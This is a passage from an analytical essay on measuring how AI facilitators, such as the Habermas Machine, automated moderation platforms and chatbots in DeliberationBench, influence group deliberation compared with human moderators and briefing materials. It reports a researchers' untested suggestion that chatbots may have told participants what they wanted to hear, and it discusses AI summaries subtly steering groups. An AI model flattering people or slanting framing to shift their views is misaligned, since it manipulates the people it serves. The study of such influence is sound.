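Tessler and colleagues did find shifts in a definite direction when they used the Habermas Machine for a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit, recruited 200 participants who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity and other respects. They met for three one-hour sessions over three weeks in 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. The share who wanted to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. There was weaker evidence of rising support for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching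 net zero emissions, and no change in views on Brexit.

All of these groups used the AI, and the article describes no control arm. The 15-point shift on prisons is therefore a before-and-after change, like the residents' rise from 48% to 56%. The prison shift could have come from the AI, the other members' arguments, or three weeks of news.

The researchers looked for AI bias in a different way, by comparing the statements with the opinions that members had written. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. For every question they also embedded a plain "agree" sentence and a plain "disagree" sentence, and drew a line between the two. The position of a text along this line gives a score for its stance. For each group, the researchers worked out what fraction of the machine's statements fell on the "agree" side of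 the group's median opinion. Then they tested whether groups that saw more of these statements moved further toward agreeing. In simplified form, the model is

shift = a + b × lean + error

where lean is that fraction and shift is the proportion of members who moved to the "agree" side. If slanted statements were pulling people along, b should be positive. The estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

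This is a sensible check on one kind of bias, but it can't replace a control group. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.25. If both quantities are plain proportions, the data are compatible with no effect and also with a 25-point difference between groups whose statements all leaned toward "agree" and groups whose statements never did. The stance scores are also noisy. For members' own opinions, they correlated at 0.64 with the positions people gave in the survey, and such noise usually pulls the estimate of b toward zero.

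The bigger problem is that b depends on differences between groups. Suppose the Habermas Machine described asylum seekers a little more sympathetically than a human mediator would, and did so in every group. All groups would be exposed equally to this common shift, so its effect would go into a, along with the effects of the members' arguments and the news. Separating these effects requires groups without the AI. The sympathetic wording might not even register as a lean, because a statement can match the group's median position while its examples and emphasis favour one side.

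Other results in the same article show that the stance of the statements is only loosely related to members' final views. After the criticism round, the statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, although minorities made up only 29% of members on average. Yet members' views moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority, the opposite of what a reader would have guessed from the statements alone. The article's summary claims that the assembly's shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", which is more than this test can establish. Assigning human mediators to some of the assembly's groups could have shown whether the prison and asylum shifts were larger or smaller without the AI.

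### Automated moderators and trained facilitators

Deliberative Polling provides better evidence about the job that a town would actually fill. In this format, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups and answers a survey before and after. Organisers train the moderators not to express opinions. Since 2018, a team at Stanford University has run many of the discussions on a video platform with no human moderator.

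*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) explains how the platform translates the human moderators' guidelines into software. Moderators should encourage everybody to talk, so the platform keeps a visible queue, caps long speeches and privately prompts quiet members. Moderators shouldn't add outside information, so the platform displays only arguments that the organisers vetted in advance. Moderators shouldn't correct false statements, so the platform doesn't check facts. The person and the machine therefore follow much the same instructions, which satisfies the first item on the list of things to hold equal.

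It also makes the platform very different from the Habermas Machine. The platform writes no summaries and takes no positions, which is where an LLM facilitator has the most room to frame an issue. The feature that comes closest to framing finds vetted arguments the group has barely discussed and suggests them to quiet members. If a group has ignored the main argument against a proposal, such a suggestion could shift the result, though a human moderator told to keep the discussion balanced might raise the same argument.

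*Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023), the first comparison with people, reports that a Japanese event on the platform performed on par with an earlier in-person event that human moderators led on a very similar topic. It also reports preliminary evidence that men and women participated more equally online. But the two events happened at different times with different people, and only one was online. If a human moderator would have done better than the software on a video call, but meeting online improved the results for other reasons, the two effects could cancel out and look like parity.

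A 2023 experiment in Finland separated the effect of the moderator from that of the medium much better. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Fishkin, Grönlund and colleagues describe a "Citizens' Parliament" on drug policy and fuel taxation. Its 671 participants were randomly assigned to meet face to face with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on a platform with automated moderation. The briefing materials, rules and access to experts were the same in all three conditions. Comparing the two human-led conditions shows the effect of meeting online. Comparing the two online conditions shows the effect of the moderator only approximately, because Zoom and the platform also differ in how people see each other and take turns.

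*671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, a report by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, says that opinions moved the same way in all three settings. Support grew for legalising cannabis and for a trial that would permit drug use, and it fell for lowering fuel tax. In their 2026 chapter, Gelauff and colleagues describe the shifts as similar in size too. They add that the findings mostly held in a randomised comparison in Nepal, where people used an audio-only version of the platform to discuss agricultural policy.

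The Finnish trial is the strongest evidence so far that software can replace trained moderators without changing the outcome of a group's deliberation. Stanford developed the platform, and two of the trial's authors, Fishkin and Alice Siu, work there, so they had an interest in the result. Random assignment limits how much this could affect the comparison, but it doesn't stop it from affecting how people interpret a small difference.

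The trial's hypothesis, set in advance, was that opinion change would not differ between the settings. The usual significance test can't confirm this, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. To show that two conditions are equivalent, researchers have to decide first what difference would matter, such as three points of support, and then check that the whole confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. The Finnish groups had about ten members each, so at any one time the 671 people made up fewer than 70 groups across three conditions, which may be too few to rule out a difference of a few points.

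Similar shifts don't show whether the moderators and the software both influenced the groups or neither did, which is a problem with any near-zero difference from a human baseline. It seems more likely that neither did, because the guidelines tell moderators that less intervention is better, and software that also intervenes little would have similar results. The trial is much weaker evidence about an AI that summarises every few minutes, or about the human facilitator it would replace.

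Another Finnish experiment, from spring 2026, tests more active uses of AI. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues assigned about 400 university students to four conditions. Some used AI to learn about the topic, some had AI integrate the group's viewpoints, some had both and some had neither. This design can show whether an AI that informs people has a different effect from one that combines their views, and whether each changes the other's effect. The conference abstract lists measures including knowledge, attitudes and trust, but gives no results.

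How to read those results will depend on who integrates the viewpoints in groups without AI. If a trained person does it, the experiment uses a human-facilitator baseline, and if nobody does, it uses a no-AI baseline. The topic, the use of AI in higher education, also matters. Students who have just had a good or bad experience with an AI may change their minds about AI for that reason alone, which wouldn't happen in a discussion of charging points.

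### What participants are told

Replacing a human facilitator with an AI changes both how the facilitator behaves and what the participants know about it. The residents might talk less openly to an AI even if it wrote exactly what a person would have written. To separate these effects, researchers can vary who facilitates and what they tell the participants about the facilitator. Suppose support for the charging points comes out as follows (again with invented numbers).

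| | Participants believe it is a person | Participants believe it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person facilitates | 58% | 55% |
| An AI facilitates | 60% | 56% |

An openly human facilitator gives 58% and an open AI gives 56%, so the full effect of the switch is −2 points. It splits into two parts:

56 − 58 = (56 − 55) + (55 − 58) = 1 − 3

The first bracket is the effect of the AI's conduct when people believe the facilitator is an AI, and the second is the effect of the AI label on a human facilitator. In this example, the AI's conduct raises support for the charging points by one point and the label lowers it by three, so bias in the AI's messages would not explain the overall fall. The split depends on whether conduct or the label changes first. If conduct changes first, under a human label, its effect is +2 and the label's effect is −4, because the label matters more when an AI is facilitating.

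Two of the four cells require researchers to deceive participants, which many ethics boards would question. A milder option is to tell everybody that the facilitator may be a person or an AI. Both groups then get the same information, but people will guess, and an AI that produces a polished paragraph in four seconds is easy to spot. The 56% for the Habermas Machine would likewise mix the effects of conduct and label if members could tell which statement came from the machine. In the main experiments they knew, because Tessler and colleagues told them that an algorithm wrote the statements.

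A much simpler comparison changes only the facilitator's label. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project with Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker as collaborators, showed people heated online conversations that an LLM had generated, each ending with a message from a facilitator. The wording was identical, but some people were told the facilitator was an AI and others that it was a human. They rated the supposed AI lower on warmth, as the researchers had expected, and also on competence. Those who had already seen the AI facilitator were much less averse to it than those who hadn't. Participants were judging conversations they weren't part of, so the experiment shows that the label changes how people see a facilitator but doesn't show that it changes what a group decides. A second study, still under way, puts people who disagree into live conversations with an AI facilitator.

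### Who agrees to take part

The label can also have an effect before the discussion starts. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults representative of the German population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or flagging disruptive behaviour. The descriptions assigned three tasks, chosen at random, to AI and the other three to people, with almost no other change in wording.

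When people did the task, 47.4% of answers indicated willingness to take part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. Respondents expected good deliberation in 56.9% of answers when people did the task and in 47.5% when AI did. The drop was larger among people who saw AI as a risk to society and smaller among those who saw benefits in it, while attitudes to technology in general made no difference. Of those who rejected at least one AI version outright, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason.

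Respondents were answering about an imaginary event, and each saw both kinds of facilitator, which may have sharpened the contrast, since a real invitation would mention only one. Experience might also soften the reaction, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper. Most participants in the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues liked having an AI once they had tried it, but people who turn down an invitation don't get that experience.

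For the town, this could change the result without changing anybody's mind. Suppose it invites 1,000 residents and turnout matches the German figures, so that 474 come if people run the groups and 400 come if an AI does. Suppose also that the 400 would come in either case and 56% of them favour the charging points, while only 40% of the other 74 do. The human-run assembly would then start at 53.5% in favour and the AI-run one at 56%. The AI would appear to have raised support by 2.5 points, although the difference existed before the discussions began.

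Most experiments can't detect whether the choice of facilitator affects who turns up, because they recruit people first and assign them to a facilitator afterwards. That order is right for measuring a facilitator's effect on a group that has already gathered. To measure the overall effect in a town, researchers would have to randomise the invitations, so that some residents are told the facilitator will be an AI and others that it will be a person. If they also asked everyone's opinion before sending the invitations, they could work out how much of the final difference came from who turned up and how much from the discussion.

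## How much human facilitators steer groups themselves

If a town measures an AI's influence by comparing it with the town's hired facilitators, the estimate leaves out any shift those facilitators cause themselves. How much this matters depends on how far human facilitators move groups and whether they all move them the same way. Experiments at an American university and in a small African country show that a person leading a discussion can have a large effect on it.

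### Moderators who took sides

In the autumn of 2007, Spada and Vreeland ran an experiment in a politics course at Yale University, which they describe in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013). They randomly divided 107 students into 24 groups of four to six, with each group drawn from a single class time. Each group spent 15 minutes discussing whether the course should require three short papers or one short paper and one long one. The students then voted by secret ballot, and did the same for two exam options. The votes were binding on the whole class, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment.

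A graduate student moderated each group and was randomly assigned either to stay neutral or to argue for one of the options. Moderators who took a side read out three short scripted statements, at the start, middle and end of the discussion. Otherwise they could only nod or shake their heads. Those arguing for the long paper said, for example, that three papers require three ideas and that students could use their short paper as a draft of the long one.

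| Moderator's position | Students | Preferred the long paper before | Voted for the long paper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41 | 8 | 7 (17%) |
| For three short papers | 34 | 4 | 1 (3%) |
| For the long paper | 32 | 4 | 12 (38%) |

Moderators who argued for the long paper raised its share of the vote by about 20 percentage points compared with neutral moderators. Those who argued for the short papers had less room to make a difference, since 83% of students with a neutral moderator chose that option anyway. The result was similar in the exam discussion, where 94% of students with neutral moderators voted for a midterm and a shorter final, compared with 74% of those whose moderator argued for a single cumulative exam.

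The size of the effect is uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point shift runs from 0.07 to 41 points and barely excludes zero. When Spada and Vreeland control for what students wanted beforehand, the estimate rises to 23 points and becomes more precise (t = 3.4). They don't adjust for the grouping of students because they formed the groups at random, but random assignment doesn't make members' votes independent after a shared discussion. With the same rough correction as for the charity experiment, the 23-point estimate would stay significant if the correlation between members' votes was below about 0.5.

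Three short statements were therefore probably enough to steer these groups, even though the moderators complained that the script paralysed them. Some students may still have changed their minds for good reasons, since a graduate student's advice about workload can be useful. Spada and Vreeland suspect that moderators have more influence outside the classroom. At meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide the city's budget, Spada saw moderators shout at participants and warn them that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects.

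The Yale experiment is less informative about the facilitators a town would hire, because a citizens' assembly normally tells its facilitators not to argue for a position. The experiment also had no unmoderated groups, so it can't show whether the neutral moderators influenced the vote.

### Discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

The United Nations Development Programme organised a national deliberation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, where people led discussions without a script. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, could study the leaders' influence because the organisers chose them at random from a pool of civil society leaders and public officials, and randomly assigned some of them to more than one group.

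Comparing groups that share a leader with groups that have different leaders helps separate the leader's effect from ordinary differences between groups. If leaders make no difference, two groups with the same leader should be no more alike than two groups with different leaders. Any extra resemblance is a sign of the leader's influence. According to Spada and Vreeland's account of the study, differences between leaders explained more than a third of the variation in outcomes.

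A third of the variance is a large effect. Suppose support for a policy varies between groups with a standard deviation of 10 points. If leaders account for a third of that variance, the standard deviation between leaders is √(100/3), or about 5.8 points. Replacing an average leader with one who is one standard deviation more favourable to the policy would raise a group's expected support by about 5.8 points.

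Humphreys and colleagues also found that groups moved toward their leaders' own preferences. This evidence is weaker because they recorded those preferences a week after the deliberation, when the groups could already have influenced the leaders. The researchers consider this unlikely, since the leaders would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced. The resemblance between groups with the same leader doesn't depend on when the researchers recorded the leaders' preferences.

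Other experiments have found that facilitators have little or no effect on groups' views. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters to discuss how the country should use its newly discovered natural gas. Deliberation increased support for independent oversight of gas revenues and for limits on government borrowing, but the researchers found no evidence that facilitators affected these results. Spada and Vreeland cite a 2009 study by Farrar and colleagues that found no robust difference in policy views between groups with active moderators and groups with passive ones. None of the moderators in that study gave an opinion.

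These results may be compatible with those from São Tomé. Public officials and civil society leaders often have a stake in national priorities, while a facilitator with careful instructions may influence a group much less. But the studies also differed in topic, country and method, and those that found no facilitator effect could have missed a small one. How much human facilitators influence a group seems to depend heavily on who they are and what they are allowed to do.

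### Impartiality is different from having no effect

In *Following From the Front*, Moore explains that deliberative theory values the "unforced force" of the better argument, a phrase associated with Jürgen Habermas. People should change their minds because of good reasons, not pressure. Moore thinks facilitation conflicts with this ideal to some extent, because a facilitator starts the discussion, guides it, and cuts it short when time runs out. But practitioners regard facilitation as essential, partly because it helps include people who would otherwise be left out.

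In *Facilitators as guardians of inclusion?*, a study of a Deliberative Poll in Finland, Huttunen notes that facilitators are generally expected to be impartial and builds on a more specific standard from the political theorist Claudia Landwehr. Landwehr considers two things most important: internal inclusion, meaning that everyone in the room can take a real part, and a plurality of opinions.

A facilitator can treat both sides impartially and still lead the group to a different result than it would have reached without them. If the quiet residents mostly oppose the charging points, bringing them into the discussion will probably lower support. The facilitator is still impartial if they would have done the same for quiet supporters.

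The Yale experiment illustrates the difference between a moderator's partiality and a moderator's effect on the vote. Besides varying the moderators' opinions, Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned some groups a strict rule that everyone had to get a turn before anyone could speak twice, with a time limit on each turn. The rule favoured neither option, but in the discussion of papers it raised the vote for the less popular one by about 17 points, whichever script the moderator used, which is almost as much as open advocacy did. The rule had no significant effect on the exam vote, perhaps because so few students held the minority view, so the finding needs repeating. Moderators who argued for the popular exam option were plainly partial but had no detectable effect on its support, which was 97% with them and 94% without.

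Some practitioners reject neutrality as a description of their work. In *The myth of neutrality*, Humber (2025) writes that she doesn't push her opinions on content but is "never neutral on process", because process affects who speaks and whose views shape the outcome. In *Opening the black box*, a conversation between Zubizarreta and Escobar (2024), Escobar goes further, saying that facilitators' role is to alter inequalities of power. Zubizarreta adds that a group without a facilitator would still have power dynamics, but nobody would challenge them.

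But a facilitator who challenges inequalities in a group isn't neutral either. Two conscientious facilitators could disagree about which inequalities to correct and how strongly. A resident who talks a lot may be dominating the group, or may be the only person who has read the budget. A facilitator who interrupts that resident and one who doesn't may both be acting impartially, but their groups could reach different conclusions.

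### The spread among facilitators as a yardstick

If human facilitators differ from one another, researchers can use those differences to judge whether an AI's effect is unusual. They take the difference between the AI's average outcome and the average outcome under human facilitators, then divide it by the standard deviation between human facilitators:

z = (E[Y(AI)] − E[Y(human)]) / σ_f

In the earlier invented example, support averaged 56% with the AI and 58% with human facilitators. If σ_f is 5 points, z is −2/5 = −0.4. If human facilitators' effects follow a normal distribution, about 69% of them would be further from the human average than the AI is, so the AI's effect on support would be fairly ordinary for a facilitator.

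The denominator has to be the spread between facilitators, which is smaller than the spread between their groups' results. Groups differ for many other reasons, such as who happens to be in them. If each facilitator leads m groups, the variance of the facilitators' averages is

σ_f² + σ_g² / m

where σ_g is again the standard deviation between groups that have the same facilitator. Suppose σ_g is 10 and each person leads one group. The results then have a standard deviation of √(25 + 100), or 11.2 points. Dividing by that figure would give z = −0.18, making the AI look less than half as unusual as it is. To separate the two kinds of variation, at least some facilitators have to lead several randomly assigned groups, as in São Tomé.

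It also takes many facilitators to estimate σ_f well. Spada and Vreeland had 12 moderators. Even if researchers could measure each moderator's effect perfectly, the 95% confidence interval for σ_f would run from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate. An AI with an estimated z of 1 could therefore have a true z anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.4.

z measures how typical the AI is compared with human facilitators, which is useful for deciding whether it would be an unusual replacement for one. It doesn't measure how much the AI steers groups compared with having no facilitator, and an AI can score low while still doing several things that a town might object to.

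A badly run facilitation service would make the AI look better, because its facilitators would vary more. If σ_f is 15 points, an AI that moves every group 15 points from the human average has a z of only 1. Better training could reduce σ_f to 3 points, and the same AI behavior would then give a z of 5. Scripts can shrink the spread further. Spada and Vreeland looked for differences between individual moderators and found none, which they attribute to the scripts. If facilitators all behave almost identically, even a one-point difference could give a very large z.

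Using this yardstick also assumes that influence is acceptable if human facilitators already have it. Some facilitators push groups by ten points, but that doesn't show that a ten-point push is acceptable.

### The same bias in a hundred groups

A low z can also hide a large effect on the overall result when one AI runs many groups. In the Yale class, some moderators pushed their groups one way and some the other, and their biases largely cancelled out. Before the discussion, 86 of the 107 students preferred three short papers, and afterwards 87 voted for them. Spada and Vreeland had deliberately balanced the scripts so that the experiment wouldn't decide the students' coursework.

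Consider a hypothetical deliberation with 100 equal-sized groups, each with a different human facilitator. Let a facilitator's bias be the number of points by which they move support compared with an unaided group. These biases are independent, average zero across all facilitators who might be hired, and have a standard deviation of 6 points. The average bias over the 100 groups then has a standard deviation of

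6 / √100 = 0.6 points

If one AI with a bias of +3 points in every group replaced the 100 people, the average shift would be 3 points, because no opposing biases would cancel it. This is a common shift, meaning a bias in the same direction in every group.

In a typical group, the AI steers less than a human facilitator does. If the human biases follow a normal distribution, about 62 of the 100 facilitators would move their groups by more than the AI's 3 points in one direction or the other. But while the AI's effect on a single group is only half the standard deviation of the human effect (z = 3/6 = 0.5), its effect on the average of all 100 groups is five times the standard deviation (z = 3/0.6 = 5). With G groups, the z-score for the average is √G times the z-score for a single group, so the AI looks more extreme as the number of groups grows.

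Whether this matters depends on how the groups' opinions become a decision. If the town pools them into one vote and unaided support would have been 49%, the AI raises it to 52% and creates a majority. Human facilitators would need an average bias of more than one point to do that, which would happen only about 5% of the time. (These figures leave out chance differences between the groups themselves, which would affect both arrangements.)

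The AI can do better than human facilitators when each group makes a separate decision. Suppose there are 100 groups, each deciding for a different town, and unaided support would be 46% in every town. The AI raises support by three points to 49% everywhere and changes no decisions. Human facilitators would create a majority in the roughly 25 towns where their bias is above four points. Those towns would get the wrong decision even though the facilitators' biases cancel out on average. If unaided support were 49% instead, the AI would change the decision in all 100 towns and the human facilitators in about 43. A single AI therefore tends to cause either no wrong decisions or a great many in the same direction.

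### When human facilitators share a bias

The calculation assumes that human facilitators' biases are independent and average zero. That may be false, because facilitators who work on the same deliberation often have similar backgrounds, training and instructions. If they share a bias c, the average human effect across G groups is centred on c, with a standard deviation of σ_f/√G. Adding groups reduces the standard deviation but does not change c.

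If c is also +3 points, the human facilitators and the AI have the same expected effect on the overall result. The AI's z is then zero, even though both moved the groups.

Recruitment is one possible source of a shared bias. Spada and Vreeland note that organisers often recruit moderators from local groups that work on particular issues, such as education. If a town recruited its 100 facilitators from environmental charities, they might all sympathise with electric cars. They could follow their instructions sincerely and still ask slightly friendlier questions about the charging points.

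Moderators' training may also steer groups towards agreement. Spada and Vreeland note that laboratory groups without moderators tend to become more extreme, while Deliberative Polls with moderators don't. They suggest that professional moderators, many of whom have trained in conflict resolution, may prefer consensus and discourage polarisation without meaning to. This is only a conjecture. Deliberative Polls also give participants briefing materials and pay their expenses, which may make the atmosphere more pleasant and could explain the difference instead.

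Instructions are the most direct source of steering shared across groups, because organisers give them to every facilitator. *Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes* discusses whether a process should allow, encourage or require contributions, and whichever the organisers choose applies in every group. If the speaking rule at Yale did raise support for the less popular option, requiring 100 facilitators to use it would shift their groups in the same direction, even if the facilitators' own opinions varied.

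Comparing facilitators with one another can't reveal a bias that they all share. The São Tomé design can detect that one leader's groups favoured roads more than another's, but if every leader had favoured roads equally, their groups would have shown no difference on that point. Finding c requires groups without a facilitator, randomly assigned alongside the others:

c = E[Y(human)] − E[Y(none)]

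A 2005 experiment by Fulwider, which Spada and Vreeland describe, compared groups with and without a moderator. It found that opinions were more likely to change in groups with a moderator. To find a common shift, researchers would also need to know whether those changes were mostly in the same direction.

Such an experiment would need about 200 groups with human facilitators and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a common shift of 3 points, assuming σ_f is 6 points and σ_g is 10. Most experiments on AI facilitation are smaller than that, so it isn't surprising that good evidence on shared human bias is hard to find.

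Researchers can partly trace where facilitators' influence comes from by randomly assigning groups facilitators from different training programmes or recruitment pools, and by varying the facilitators' instructions. If groups led by people from environmental charities end up four points more favourable to the charging points than groups led by retired magistrates, recruitment matters, although the comparison won't show which set of facilitators moved its groups. It would also help to record every facilitator's opinion before the discussions begin, since the São Tomé study recorded opinions only afterwards.

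Organisers can reduce the risk without waiting for this evidence. Spada and Vreeland recommend choosing and assigning moderators at random, or having moderators with opposing views work together. Random assignment makes it harder for an interest group to place its own people where they would have the most influence, but it can't remove a bias shared by the whole pool. To address that, organisers would need to recruit from several pools whose biases differ. Similarly, dividing the groups among several AI models would help only to the extent that the models' biases differ in direction.

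## Comparing with briefing materials and deliberative polls

Human facilitators are an awkward reference point if they may share a bias. A town could instead use a briefing baseline, which is what residents would think after reading a fair account of the issue. For the charging points, the briefing might be a ten-page booklet on costs, locations and likely users. The comparison then depends on who wrote the booklet and what they left out.

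### How organisers make a briefing

Some of the best-documented briefings come from Deliberative Polls. Organisers send participants "carefully balanced" materials and also publish them, according to *What is Deliberative Polling®?* by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

In America in One Room, a national deliberative poll held in 2019, voters influenced the choice of subjects, but experts had much more control over the arguments presented. The organisers used an ordinary opinion poll to find the five areas that mattered most to registered voters, including immigration and healthcare. According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, policy experts from both main parties and an advisory committee then prepared and vetted a booklet with arguments for and against proposals in each area.

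The briefing for the Tanzanian deliberation on natural gas was a video. *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* (Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues, 2018) lists a study group of 21 people who guided the design of the poll. The group included politicians from the ruling party and two other parties, civil servants, academics, industry bodies and transparency campaigners. Each member is listed with an institution or a party, so nobody took part simply as a member of the public.

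In practice, "balanced" usually means that people who disagree about the issue have checked the materials. This is a reasonable test because a Republican expert has a motive to notice a weak version of a Republican argument. But the reviewers can only catch problems that at least one of them cares about. If neither party wants a policy, both parties' experts may approve a booklet that omits it. Giving each side the same number of arguments also doesn't make the arguments equally persuasive, and readers can't easily tell whether one side seems more persuasive because of its case or only because of its examples.

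The list of proposals can be slanted even if the arguments about each one are fair. Suppose the town's booklet gives three good arguments for and three against putting charging points in the districts with the most electric cars. Residents who would prefer to put them in poorer districts, or to spend the money on buses, won't find their option in it.

The briefing also shapes the discussion. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) explain in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* that moderators try to make sure groups consider every argument in the materials. Other arguments come up only if a participant or an expert thinks of them.

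### Three references that are easy to confuse

"Compared with a balanced briefing" can mean several things.

| Reference | What people do | What a comparison with AI-facilitated groups shows |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing alone | Read the materials and answer a survey | The combined effect of discussion and the AI |
| Briefing plus discussion | Read the materials and discuss them without AI | The effect of the AI |
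| Past deliberative poll | Different people read, discussed and questioned experts some years ago | Whether opinions moved in a similar way |

Public consultation surveys are an example of using a briefing without group discussion. According to Participedia, respondents go online individually, read a briefing, evaluate arguments for and against a proposal, and then give a recommendation.

Suppose 53% of residents favour the charging points after reading the booklet alone, 50% after reading it and discussing it unaided, and 56% after reading it and discussing it with the AI. (These numbers are invented too.) Measured against the booklet alone, the AI groups are three points higher, but this mixes two effects:

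56 − 53 = (56 − 50) + (50 − 53) = 6 − 3

The AI raised support by six points, while discussion on its own would have lowered it by three, perhaps because a participant pointed out who owns the electric cars. Treating the net three-point difference as the AI's influence would underestimate that influence by half.

An AI facilitator can influence groups even when their support shifts about as much as in a deliberative poll elsewhere. Suppose that support rose by nine percentage points in another town's deliberative poll on charging points, and by eight in this town's AI groups, from 48% to 56%. If this town's unaided groups also started at 48% but rose by only two points, most of the rise in the AI groups came from the AI.

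Using the same booklet in every condition has an advantage. If its slant adds s points to every group's support, the slant cancels out of the influence estimate:

(Y(AI) + s) − (Y(none) + s) = Y(AI) − Y(none)

Researchers can measure the AI's influence correctly even with a biased booklet. The bias shifts every group's conclusion by the same s points, so it cancels out when groups with the AI are compared with groups without it. It doesn't cancel out if the AI repeats the booklet's arguments, because the slant then affects the AI groups more.

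### How much comes from information and how much from discussion

If reading the booklet has little effect on opinions, comparing the AI groups with people who only read it is almost the same as comparing them with people who did nothing. The Tanzanian experiment suggests this can happen. Birdsall and colleagues surveyed 2,001 people and brought nearly 400 of them to Dar es Salaam for two days of deliberation. Deliberation reduced support for fuel subsidies and for handing out gas revenue as cash. A separate group only received information about gas policy. They learned more about gas but showed none of these changes in opinion.

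Farrar and colleagues found something similar among 133 people from the New Haven, Connecticut, area, who spent a weekend in 2002 discussing whether to expand the local airport's passenger service and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone got briefing materials on both questions in advance. Eight of the 16 small groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport first, and the other eight discussed revenue sharing first. Everyone answered the survey again halfway through, when each person had discussed only one of the questions.

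J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that people who had discussed revenue sharing changed their views dramatically, while those who had only received the briefing didn't change theirs. Discussing the airport made less difference, probably because people already knew a lot about it. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

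This would matter for charging points, which few residents are likely to have thought about much. But the wider evidence on familiarity is weak. The published version of the New Haven study reports a correlation of −0.61, across seven deliberative polls, between what participants knew beforehand and how much opinions changed. With seven polls, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

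*When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) found the opposite in a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue, where jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer suggest that people do much of their deliberating internally. This fits the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which people who reflected with an AI changed their opinions mainly before they met their group.

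The studies may disagree partly because they draw the line between information and discussion in different places. Each New Haven session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, and the Tanzanian participants also questioned experts and policymakers. In a citizens' jury, hearing expert witnesses usually counts as information, so time with an expert could count as discussion in one study and information in another. Listening to witnesses also takes more attention than skimming a booklet at home. The Australian result comes from one jury that received the information first, so some jurors may have had little left to change their minds about by the time they talked.

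Stanford University, an organiser of a 2021 poll on climate and energy, says in a question-and-answer sheet that people changed their minds mostly because they learned more about climate change, but it also mentions balanced dialogue. A before-and-after survey can't separate the effects of learning and dialogue.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's project *California Considers* had two control groups, only one of which received a video briefing. Comparing them isolates the effect of the video. To isolate an AI facilitator's effect as well, an experiment would need groups that watch the video, question the same experts and then talk without the AI.

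### What DeliberationBench measured

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx) uses past deliberative polls as a standard for judging how AI models influence people. It takes 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine are about taxes, benefits, climate and energy, or voting. The other 36 come from a forum Meta convened on how AI chatbots should behave, including whether they should be as humanlike as possible.

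The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, chatted with the model and rated the proposals again. About three-quarters discussed the topic, and the rest chatted about travel. The topic discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and the models' only standing instruction in them was not to reveal their name or company.

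Participants talked to the AI one-to-one and never met each other, so it had no group discussion to summarise and no turns to manage. The experiment therefore provides no estimate of how much an AI facilitator influences a group, but researchers could apply the same standard to an AI facilitator.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the AI chats with the average change in the earlier poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support in the chats too. The association was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), and it held within political parties and among people who started with different attitudes. It wasn't significant among people who chatted about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

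Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic caused the resemblance. That's plausible, but the difference between the two conditions needs its own test. The travel condition had a third as many people, so the random error in its averages was about 1.7 times as large. That extra error would have weakened the observed association even if the true association had been the same in both conditions.

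The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 points after the AI chats but fell by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was significant compared with opinions before the chat (p < 0.01) but not compared with the travel condition (p = 0.07), so answering the survey twice may explain part of it. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls. After the AI chats it was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change.

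Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. The wider spread may also have occurred because participants never had to listen to anyone who disagreed with them. In a facilitated group they would have to, so the wider spread may not occur there.

The six models had similar effects on opinions, although participants liked some much more than others. This suggests that dividing groups among several models may do little to cancel out the models' biases. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

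### Why a benchmark isn't a counterfactual

A counterfactual is what the same people would have concluded without the AI. A normative benchmark is an example of good influence that serves as a standard for judging other influence. In *DeliberationBench*, the travel chats estimate the counterfactual and the past polls are the benchmark. For each proposal, the two quantities are

AI influence = E[change with AI discussion] − E[change with travel chat]

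poll shift = average after deliberation − average before

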